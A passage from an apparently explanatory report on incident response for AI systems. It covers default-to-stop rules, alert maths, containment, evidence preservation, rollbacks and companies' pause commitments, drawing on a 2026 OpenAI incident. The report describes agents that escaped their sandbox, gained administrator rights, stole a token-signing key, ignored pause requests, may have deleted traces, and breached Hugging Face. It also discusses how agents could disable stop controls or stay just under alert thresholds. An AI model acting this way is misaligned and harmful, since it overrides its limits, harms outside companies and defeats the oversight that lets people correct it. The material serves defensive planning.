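| Decider | The safety lead on call. Project staff may give evidence but have no vote. |
| Deputy | The security lead on call, whom the pager calls after five minutes without an answer |
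| Default | If neither has recorded evidence by minute 30 that the alert is false, software ends the run and pauses all other runs of that model with tools. At level 4 it does this immediately. |
| Exceptions | Anyone on call may stop more than the rule requires. Only the head of safety may stop less, in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee the same day. |
| Restart | Staff know the cause and have closed the route, testers have tried and failed to reopen it, and someone has searched other runs for the same behaviour. Two people sign, one of them from outside the project. |

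Any request that reaches an outside service counts toward the threshold, even if it gets nothing useful, because it still proves that a way out exists. According to a Romanian news report, Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI learned this from an incident in September 2026. It found that when handling alerts, it had sometimes taken an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that the agent had not got out, although the agent's requests had reached outside services.

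A silent monitor counts as a signal because an agent may be able to interfere with it. In July, OpenAI's agents could read 956 secrets stored in the company's systems, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Under the sample default-to-stop rule, activity stops unless someone shows within a set time that it is safe to continue. With the opposite default, the system would keep running if someone's phone battery died or an argument went unresolved. The time limit runs from the alert, not from its acknowledgement, because someone can acknowledge an alert within seconds and then spend hours studying it.

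The rows on the decider, the deputy and the exceptions set out who may order a stop, overrule it or approve a restart. The sample keeps the project's own staff out of the decision because they have the most to lose from a stop. It also makes stopping easier than continuing, since an engineer needs no permission to stop too much, but a manager who wants to stop less has to sign for that decision.

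A restart needs its own conditions because the pressure to resume grows with every idle day. The blogger thezvi quotes an example from OpenAI in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. The company had given some staff an internal model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and only then restored access.

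### When a flag justifies a stop

Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm of letting the system continue, and *C* the cost of stopping it. On average, continuing costs *p* × *H*, so stopping is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*H*.

People tend to misjudge *p*. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is truly dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 runs, this gives:

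| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags (8.7%) are correct. The monitor is good, but dangerous runs are so rare that its few mistaken flags on harmless runs outnumber them.

A flag this unreliable can still justify interrupting work. Suppose a stop costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a dangerous run would do $5 million of damage. The expected harm of continuing is then 0.087 × $5 million, or about $434,000, so stopping is clearly right even though the alert is probably false. Continuing would be reasonable only if the possible damage were below about $230,000.

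The estimate of damage is always a guess, especially when the damage would fall on another company. In this example, though, the guess could be twenty times too high without changing the answer. The formula is also slightly biased against stopping, because it counts *C* as a loss even when the alert is real and the company would have had to stop eventually.

The same flag can justify a small stop but not a large one. If halting every evaluation in the company cost $1 million, with the same $5 million at stake, the threshold would be 20%, well above the 8.7% chance that a flagged run is dangerous. Suppose someone then runs a second check that catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag about 86 of the 95 dangerous runs and about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. A run flagged by both checks would then have a 63% chance of being dangerous, which is enough to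 justify the large stop. This holds only if the two checks make mistakes independently, and two monitors built on the same model might well make the same ones.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that the monitor in the company's customer products can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem, and that a flag doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed. Interrupting one conversation causes little disruption, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify it.

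The 8.7% figure also depends on where the flag comes from. If 1 run in 10 were dangerous, as might happen in a hacking test with safeguards off, 91% of the same monitor's flags would be right. Harmless agents in such a test would probably set off more false alarms, since their job is to probe computers. But even if the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of them, about 35% of its flags would be right. Staff who dismiss an alert because it came from a hacking test may therefore be dismissing one that is more likely than usual to be right.

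Finally, the formula helps people decide whether to keep the system running while they investigate. If the $5 million of damage built up evenly over ten hours, each half-hour would add $250,000. Waiting half an hour after a flag with an 8.7% chance of being right would therefore cost about $22,000 on average. A half-hour pause that costs $2,000 would be much cheaper, which is why the sample rule is to pause the system first and then investigate.

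### How false alarms wear a rule down

The calculation treats every flag the same, but responders who see many false alarms start to close alerts after a glance. With the figures above, they see more than ten false alarms for each real one, and there is a 40% chance that any ten flags in a row are all false. If each flag takes half an hour to investigate, 100,000 runs create 547 hours of work, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. If responders wrongly dismiss half of the real alerts, they and the monitor together catch about 48% of dangerous runs instead of 95%, although the monitor works as well as before.

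Catching more dangerous runs barely raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 100 dangerous runs, only 9.1% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the share of harmless runs it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise that figure to 49%. Teams that want people to respect a stop rule should therefore reduce false alarms first, provided they don't do it by ignoring the less obvious dangerous cases.

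Outsiders can't yet do this calculation for a real company. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that about 1,000 conversations involving OpenAI's internal coding agents caused alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and none caused an alert of the highest severity. These counts exclude any dangerous conversations the monitor missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure how many are missed on real traffic.

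### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

OpenAI had an incident response plan when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it announced severity-based triggers for misbehaviour by its own models only afterwards. Before that, staff decided case by case.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know the board existed or understand its significance in early July. A rule triggered by one unapproved request would have forced a decision 46 days before the break-in. It might also have affected what the model learned, since some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had trained while the earlier board and the internet access were available.

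On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym hacking test. They also recognised that agents were using Artifactory, the internal software store, as a message board and as a way to move through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

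OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, though scanning networks may have looked like normal behaviour for agents in a hacking test. The responders had already established that the activity was real, so *p* was close to 1 and the only open question was how much harm it could do, which they may have underestimated. The evening before, agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory and used it to create two accounts, and on 29 June they began to run their own commands there.

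It is easy to be unfair to the people on call in hindsight, and OpenAI concedes only that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Still, there was a case for a pause even without foreseeing an attack on another company, because the agents had already left the area where they were supposed to work and pausing one evaluation disrupts little work.

Artifactory failed late on 4 July because the agents had overloaded it. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, plug-ins that could run commands and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. This first firm stop happened because the software failed, eight days after staff had diagnosed the problem.

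The restart was probably the most damaging decision. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. The repairs had fixed particular flaws but didn't stop agents from looking for new ones. There had been a hint of this on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed them at the time. Under the sample rule, testers would have had to attack the rebuilt service before any restart, and they might have found the remaining route.

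On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. This time responders stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after they began investigating, and containment began on 20 July. They did not yet know of any link to Hugging Face, and they acted on much the same kind of evidence that had seemed insufficient on 27 June.

### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

OpenAI first described a new monitoring and pause procedure in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If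 they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Because the rule says "conclusively", a responder who is 90% sure that an alert is false still has to pause, which is the right choice under the calculation above when the possible harm is large. But the activity may continue during the two half-hours, which add up to an hour, and the first half-hour is only a goal. The pause also depended on people acting. In August, OpenAI was still building software to end an evaluation if the people it paged didn't respond, and it had not yet settled the severity levels or the decision rights. With three teams on the pager and no single decider, each team may wait for another to act.

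The monitoring covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) when they involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have critical hacking ability, and it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. It estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. This is a large ongoing burden compared with an occasional pause.

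OpenAI later replayed the July records through the new system. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A procedure that took an hour would have finished well before the breach. But the designers knew about this incident when they built the monitors, and on 27 June OpenAI already had an alert and a correct diagnosis but no rule requiring a pause in response.

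A real incident tested the procedure on 20 September. An agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. An alert followed within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute limit began with the alert, the pause came about two hours late.

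A default that takes effect only when nobody responds, like the one OpenAI described in August, would not have stopped this run either, because somebody had responded. The countdown has to continue until someone produces evidence. Mediafax adds that OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, and that the monitors had underrated the severity of some of them. OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening.

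OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that its repairs worked and completing further tests in which people or models attack the defences. It would not resume the run with the offending model. Training restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The conditions for resuming were much stricter than those of 7 July, although OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

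OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, detailed and evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. This applies the logic of a default-to-stop rule to a whole project, since the people who want to continue have to justify doing so.

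In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can block any research job from getting further model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case, and that a monitoring system can itself trigger a stop. If Control Room fails, all jobs lose access to the models, so the default is again to stop. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The automatic stop that OpenAI was still building in August therefore seems to exist for at least this trigger.

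Slower decisions go through committees. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These groups can't respond to an alert within half an hour, but they are well suited to approving a restart.

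### Fixed rules and human judgement

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right mix of automation and human judgement depends on the kind of incident. He divides catastrophic losses of control into accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, and adversarial cases, in which a system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that act automatically, like trading halts on a stock exchange, because cutting the connection between the systems ends the incident. An adversarial system adapts to each measure and may lie low until the measure is lifted, so for these cases he prefers a planned series of steps that authorised people order and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

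The distinction between an accident and an adversary is useful for smaller incidents too, but nobody can rely on it at the first alert. In July, OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to get the answers to a test, which sounds like an accident of training, but they also worked around each new barrier, as an adversary would.

The July and September incidents support different sides of this dispute. On 27 June, people who understood what the agents were doing decided to let them continue, when a fixed rule would have stopped them. On 20 September the automatic stop failed, and a person ended the run. An AI agent that learns a fixed threshold can also stay just below it. Under the sample rule, it could try two forbidden addresses every hour without setting off the alarm. Companies should probably keep the exact numbers out of documents that their models can read.

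Who decides should probably depend more on how disruptive the stop would be than on the type of incident. Software can pause a single run without asking, because the pause disrupts little and is reversible. A person should decide, within a time limit, whether to shut down a product or a whole computing cluster, because that can itself do harm. Every rule needs room for judgement when something unforeseen happens, and that judgement does less damage if people can add a stop freely but can cancel one only on the record.

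### Whether a company can bind itself

The rules so far cover single alerts and stops of hours or days. AI companies also make longer-term promises in frontier safety policies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) defines these as frameworks in which developers commit in advance to take safety measures once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. The trigger is usually a test result, and the stop could last months.

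Companies word their commitments to stop quite differently. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 committed the company to stop developing a model if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, was more flexible. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or deployment on hold or introduce additional protocols. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI promised a temporary full shutdown if keeping a system running would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe.

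In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, crossing a red line *can* lead to restrictions on further development or release. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to "respond appropriately", including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that proceeding would pose an unacceptable risk. None of these promises contains a deadline, and each leaves the company to judge whether the condition has been met.

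Anthropic made one of the firmest promises in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, which committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main reason was that a developer that stops alone lets those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also thought some of the strictest requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

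The argument about competitors fits the formula. If a rival is about to cause the same harm anyway, stopping prevents less of it, so *H* is smaller and the case for a pause is weaker. But every developer can make this argument about every other, and then nobody stops. Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, and a pledge to pause is useful only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If the company can withdraw the pledge as that disadvantage grows, others have little reason to rely on it. In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly, which is better than keeping the pledge and quietly ignoring it.

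The argument against unilateral pauses hardly applies to incidents, whatever its merits for a pause of many months. Pausing one run for half an hour, or one evaluation for a week, doesn't give any competitor a meaningful lead. A company that thinks unilateral pauses in development are futile can still adopt the sample rule in full.

OpenAI's conduct since July is some evidence that companies will stop voluntarily even when it disrupts major work. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It suspended work again in September, and it later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. But the August and September pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI decided how long they lasted. They show that the company was willing to stop under close public scrutiny, but not that it would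 follow a rule when nobody outside the company knew of the alert.

A developer that breaks its safety commitments can now also violate the law. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as Zhang and colleagues explain, and New York's RAISE Act contains a similar duty. But the developer still writes the framework and may change it. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. These rules would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge, and they give companies a reason to promise less in the first place.

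Two arrangements would make a self-imposed rule harder to evade. A company could give someone outside its management the right to order a stop or veto a restart. It could also regularly publish how often each trigger fired, how long each stop took and how often someone overruled it. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has ended or how many false alerts led to a stop. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff follow the rule or routinely waive it.

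## Carrying out a pause, rollback or shutdown

An order to stop isn't fully carried out until staff have stopped every copy of the system, and agents can do a lot in the meantime. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In between, according to OpenAI, agents got into the company's store of secrets at 14:43, took full control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. The responders presumably spent much of that time working out what was happening. A written procedure doesn't make the diagnosis much faster, but it means responders don't also have to work out how to stop the system.

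The steps, in working order, are:

1. List every running copy of the system and every model derived from it.
2. Block new starts.
3. Freeze or end the running work.
4. Revoke the credentials it used.
5. Cut its network paths.
6. Preserve the evidence.
7. Restore a known good version.
8. Verify that the stop and the repair worked.
9. Approve the restart.

Different people can block, freeze, revoke and cut at the same time. Preserving evidence has to begin before anyone cleans a machine.

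### Listing every copy

Responders can't compile a list of a model's running copies during an incident. A research model may be running in training jobs, evaluations and employees' coding tools, and anyone with access to a saved checkpoint can start another copy. METR reports that the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and that about 1,200 of those agents used the message board. At this scale, responders need software that can select runs by model, task or owner and stop them all at once. OpenAI was still developing such a tool in August.

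The list should record each checkpoint's parent, because a model's name may not show which model it came from. Suppose one team adapts Model M for customer support and calls the result "support-bot-2", while another trains a smaller model on M's answers. A search for all descendants of M's checkpoint would find both models, even though a search for "M" would miss them.

The list can miss models if people can start them without leaving an entry, for example by copying the weights to their own directory. Requiring every job to load its weights through one service that records each load addresses this. Staff can then check that record against independent evidence, such as a scan of the storage system for very large files or the computing bill. A large file or processor use with no matching entry may indicate an unlisted copy.

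### Blocking new starts and ending running work

Responders block new jobs before ending running ones because cluster management software usually restarts jobs that stop unexpectedly. New jobs can also pick up where the old ones left off. More agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. If someone had ended only the first batch, the later ones would still have found its notes.

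A block works only if every job has to pass through it. A researcher's script that calls the model directly, for example, could bypass it. On 20 July OpenAI removed ExploitGym from its index of evaluations and also made any attempt to run it fail. Removing it from the index alone would have stopped only people who looked for it there.

Responders then have to choose between ending the running work and freezing it. Ending a process is simple but erases its memory. Freezing halts the process with its memory intact, so staff can examine it later or let it continue if the alert was false. This requires sandboxes that support freezing from outside, and connections may time out while the process is frozen. Freezing also becomes unreliable if the agent controls the machine that does it, as two agents did by the night of 9 July. Responders would then have to act from outside that machine, through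 the cloud provider's controls or by cutting the power.

A stop has to cover the whole group of agents at once. In July, stopping only the main coordinator on the message board would have achieved little. METR estimates that this agent handed out about 10% of the assignments in its active periods, and it was itself the designated successor of the agent that had started the board.

Sending the agents a message to stop isn't enough either, since it works only if they comply. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent complained on the board that another group of agents had ignored requests to pause. Those requests came from other agents, and a person might have had more success, but a shutdown shouldn't depend on their compliance.

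Even a complete stop leaves behind any programs that the agents have started. On Hugging Face's servers, agents installed a script that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. The script didn't need a language model to run. If OpenAI had ended every agent on the evening of 11 July, the script would presumably have kept checking for commands until someone at Hugging Face removed it.

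As it happened, the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended.

### Revoking credentials and cutting the network

To revoke an agent's credentials, staff need to know which ones it had and be able to cancel them without cutting off everyone else. This is easiest if each run gets its own short-lived credential. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for Artifactory, the internal software store, so cancelling it would have affected all of them.

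Cancelling credentials doesn't stop an agent that can make new ones. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens. Anyone with this key could produce a token that Artifactory would accept as genuine. OpenAI notes that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program in the system, because they could return with new credentials at any time. Staff in this position should replace the signing key before removing the accounts, since an intruder who still has the key can create the accounts again.

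An overlooked credential is more dangerous the longer it stays valid. On 9 July, agents obtained Artifactory tokens that were valid for a year. A fifteen-minute token would probably expire before responders had finished their list.

Some credentials belong to outsiders, and only the owner or the issuing service can cancel them. In those cases, the developer can only warn those parties and cut its own agents' access to the services.

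To cut off the agents' network access, responders need a switch outside the agents' environment and a map of the routes out, which is usually incomplete. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but Artifactory did, and agents used it as a relay. On 19 July, the agents also created public load balancers, which direct internet traffic to internal servers. This may have opened a way in from outside.

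The next day OpenAI at first denied all outbound access from its research sandboxes, deleted private links to its web cache and blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Denying all access is crude, but responders can do it without knowing every route, and they can reopen the necessary ones later. It can also cut off log delivery or lock out the responders, so logs and responders both need a separate path that agents can't use.

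An agent that notices its credentials failing one after another may change its behaviour or hide its work. If freezing is possible, it is therefore safer to freeze everything before revoking the credentials.

### Keeping the stop control out of reach

In July, the agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster and obtained access tokens for its secrets store and for the platform that builds and installs software in the research environment. On 19 July, they replaced the programs that received connections to a test target with programs they controlled. If OpenAI's stop control had run in that cluster, with its password in that secrets store, the agents could have deleted the control or restarted whatever it had stopped. OpenAI reports no attempt to disable a shutdown, but it concludes that developers should assume models may attack the control environment.

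An agent can do this without being hostile to people. It can't finish its task once it has stopped, so a stop control is an obstacle like any other, and the July agents worked around obstacles for days.

The control should therefore run under a separate cloud account, with credentials kept out of the agents' environment and no network route from the sandboxes. It should also act on something the agents can't do without, preferably the model's output, because an agent whose model no longer responds can't plan anything new, wherever its sandbox is.

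If a shutdown control works by sending a "stop" message, an agent that cuts the connection can keep running. A lease makes stopping the default, because the model servers respond only while they hold a permission that the control renews, say, every minute. If an agent cuts the connection, the permission expires and the agent stops within a minute. However, a fault in the lease system also halts all legitimate work, and a lease has no effect on copied weights running on a server that doesn't check for one.

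A response team should also have a secure communication channel with separate accounts, set up before an incident. In July, agents obtained several kinds of access token for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. An intruder with such access might learn which accounts staff were about to close.

### Preserving evidence without delaying the stop

Stopping an AI agent quickly can destroy evidence. Ending a process erases what was in its memory, such as open connections, decrypted keys and commands never written to disk. Reinstalling the machine also erases its files. But copying everything first gives the agent more time to do harm.

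The conflict is less severe for the model than for its sandbox. A language model's weights normally stay the same during a run, so investigators can largely rebuild its state from the checkpoint and the text it received, but only if the scaffold sent the transcript elsewhere during the run. They can't rebuild the sandbox's half-finished programs and temporary files this way.

Freezing the sandboxes before copying their memory resolves most of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the agents quickly. Suppose 1,000 sandboxes each use 8 GB of memory, or 8 TB in total, and the storage system can accept 2 GB per second. Copying everything would take about 67 minutes, which is far too long to leave the agents running. If staff can freeze the sandboxes within seconds, they can copy the memory afterwards. If they can't, they might end 990 sandboxes immediately and spend 40 seconds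 copying the other ten. Where even 40 seconds could cause serious harm, they should end all the sandboxes immediately and accept losing the memory. The procedure should specify this choice in advance, because investigators and responders will want different things.

Investigators generally capture evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. For an AI incident, the order might be:

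| Order | Evidence | What destroys it | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory, running processes and open connections | Ending the process or restarting the machine | Snapshot of the frozen machine |
| 2 | Temporary files and sandbox disks | A reset, or the end of the job | Copy of the disk |
| 3 | Agents' messages and files in shared services | Overwriting by agents, or a clean-up | Copy, then block further writing |
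| 4 | Accounts, permissions and tokens | Removal by responders | Export, then disable |
| 5 | Logs on affected machines | Tampering, or replacement by newer logs | Copy, and compare with logs held elsewhere |
| 6 | Transcripts and central logs | Routine deletion | Legal hold |
| 7 | Checkpoints, prompts and configurations | Replacement or deliberate deletion | Restricted storage |

Whoever makes a copy should hash it immediately and record the time and their own name, so that others can later confirm that nobody has changed it. The developer can't know how soon evidence on other companies' systems will disappear, so it should ask those companies early on to preserve it, which takes only a few minutes.

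Some of the July evidence may have been deleted before responders could reach it. Agent-created pods (groups of containers that a cluster runs as one unit) and storage volumes were deleted at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI's chronology doesn't identify who deleted them, but if the agents did, they were removing traces of their own activity.

OpenAI's earlier clean-up shows how a repair can erase something that nobody has recognised as important. Rebuilding Artifactory on 5 and 6 July cleared the agents' first message board. OpenAI calls this a side effect, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists deleting the messages as one of the company's steps, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI had preserved the storage first, and its chronology includes messages from before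 the rebuild. Wiping the board delayed the agents by less than three days, and they were using a new one by the afternoon of 8 July.

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled the repositories that agents had used for the new board, which blocked further use but kept the contents. The agents' files in an outside company's storage were harder to handle because they were publicly accessible and some contained working credentials. OpenAI preserved a copy of these files as well as removing them. They later provided the link to Hugging Face, which OpenAI would have lost if it had only deleted them.

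### OpenAI's containment from 20 to 29 July

OpenAI cut off the evaluation and the network within about a day of beginning to halt runs, but took much longer to stop the model.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July, first hours | Ended six pods that models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and closed the known routes to higher privileges |
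| Later on 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the research sandboxes' access to Artifactory |
| By 23 July | Reportedly shut down all workloads that used the research model's family, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a trained model) related to the research model, and did the same for derivative models |
| 29 July | Shut down another checkpoint of the same family, which had little traffic and had escaped notice |

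OpenAI also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster along with its database and storage. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

Blocking ExploitGym ended only one use of the model. In principle, another evaluation or a researcher's own session could still have run it, so a procedure has to stop models as well as tasks. OpenAI doesn't explain how the stop on 25 July relates to the shutdown reported two days earlier. If every workload had ended by the 23rd, there should have been little left to stop. The report may have covered only some kinds of work, or the list it relied on may have been incomplete.

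The checkpoint found on 29 July is clearer evidence of an incomplete list. It turned up nine days after containment began and six days after the family's workloads had supposedly all been shut down. People who look for running models by their traffic will find the busiest first and may miss a copy with little traffic, which can have the same abilities and misbehave in the same ways.

This checkpoint probably posed only a modest danger, because OpenAI had already blocked the hacking test and restricted the network. The slow search is more worrying, because only a few employees used the model, and one built into thousands of products would be much harder to trace. If OpenAI had recorded every checkpoint's parent and where it was running, it could have produced the list on 20 July with a single query.

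### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback lets users keep working while the faulty version is out of service. It requires stored copies of the earlier version's weights, system prompt, scaffold, tools and safety filters. The prompts and data sent to the earlier version must also be compatible with it. Staff need a rollback procedure they have already tested and enough computing capacity to run both versions during the change.

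In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

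It was sensible to change the prompt before rolling back the model, because editing text is simpler than loading different weights on a great many servers without interrupting the service. The prompt change gave OpenAI time to carry out the rollback, which removed the cause. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

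It was also an easy case, since the previous version had served the same users only days before. But the update had combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory, and the rollback removed them all. Companies that release changes separately can withdraw the faulty one and keep the rest.

Knight Capital, the trading firm whose losses O'Brien and colleagues cite as an example of speed, shows how a partial rollback can make things worse. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order in the case, describes how Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the market so that it could join a new trading programme starting on 1 August 2012. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Orders for the new programme carried a flag that determined how the new code handled them. Years earlier, Knight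 had used the same flag to activate a different function, Power Peg, and the eighth server still had the Power Peg code.

Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that kept count and had not retested Power Peg. So when flagged orders reached the eighth server, it kept sending smaller orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. The other seven servers worked correctly.

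Staff looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then ran the old code too, and because incoming orders still carried the flag, they activated Power Peg there as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. The SEC puts the loss at over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. O'Brien and colleagues give a somewhat lower total.

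The old code had been harmless only because no orders with the flag were arriving. A version is therefore "known good" only for the inputs on which it has worked. A similar problem could occur with an agent. Suppose the new version of a tool simulates a deletion when a command carries the label "test", while the old version ignores the label and deletes the data. If staff roll back the tool but not the scaffold that adds the label, every simulated deletion will become a real one.

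Disconnecting all eight of Knight Capital's servers would have stopped the trading even if no one understood the fault. But according to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting its order system when it malfunctioned, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. When harm is growing by the minute, operators should fully stop the system before attempting a rollback.

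A stored version may also no longer match its label. Starting on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted software package in Artifactory's cache with one of the same name that agents controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any job had used the replacement. But if staff had rebuilt a machine from that cache, they might have installed the agents' software. Before restoring anything, staff should compare its hash with one recorded before the incident and kept where the agents couldn't reach it.

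In the db-7 case, rolling back to an earlier model wouldn't help, because it would read the same outdated memory note. Staff need to correct that note and the later one where the agent recorded the deletion as a success. It is better to copy only the missing accounts from the backup than to restore the whole database. If the backup dates from 03:00, a full restore at 10:30 would discard seven and a half hours of changes to the other 45,808 accounts.

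Customers may also need a fallback. In one scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, the developer sharply limits use of its model but exempts safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, that it approved beforehand. It contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss moving to different systems. A customer with no such arrangement may object most strongly to a stop that everyone else considers necessary.

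### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes what a system will do next, but it doesn't undo the trades and purchases the system has already made or the emails it has sent. Knight's loss came from the positions it still held when its system stopped: about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

Leaked data also can't be taken back. The July agents copied a private archive from Hugging Face's systems, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. The owner of such a dataset can delete it, but that doesn't remove any copies others have already downloaded. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but has no similar fix for a stolen document.

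The same applies to copied weights. Changing the encryption keys, as OpenAI did in July, protects the company's own files from then on, but doesn't affect a readable copy that someone has already taken.

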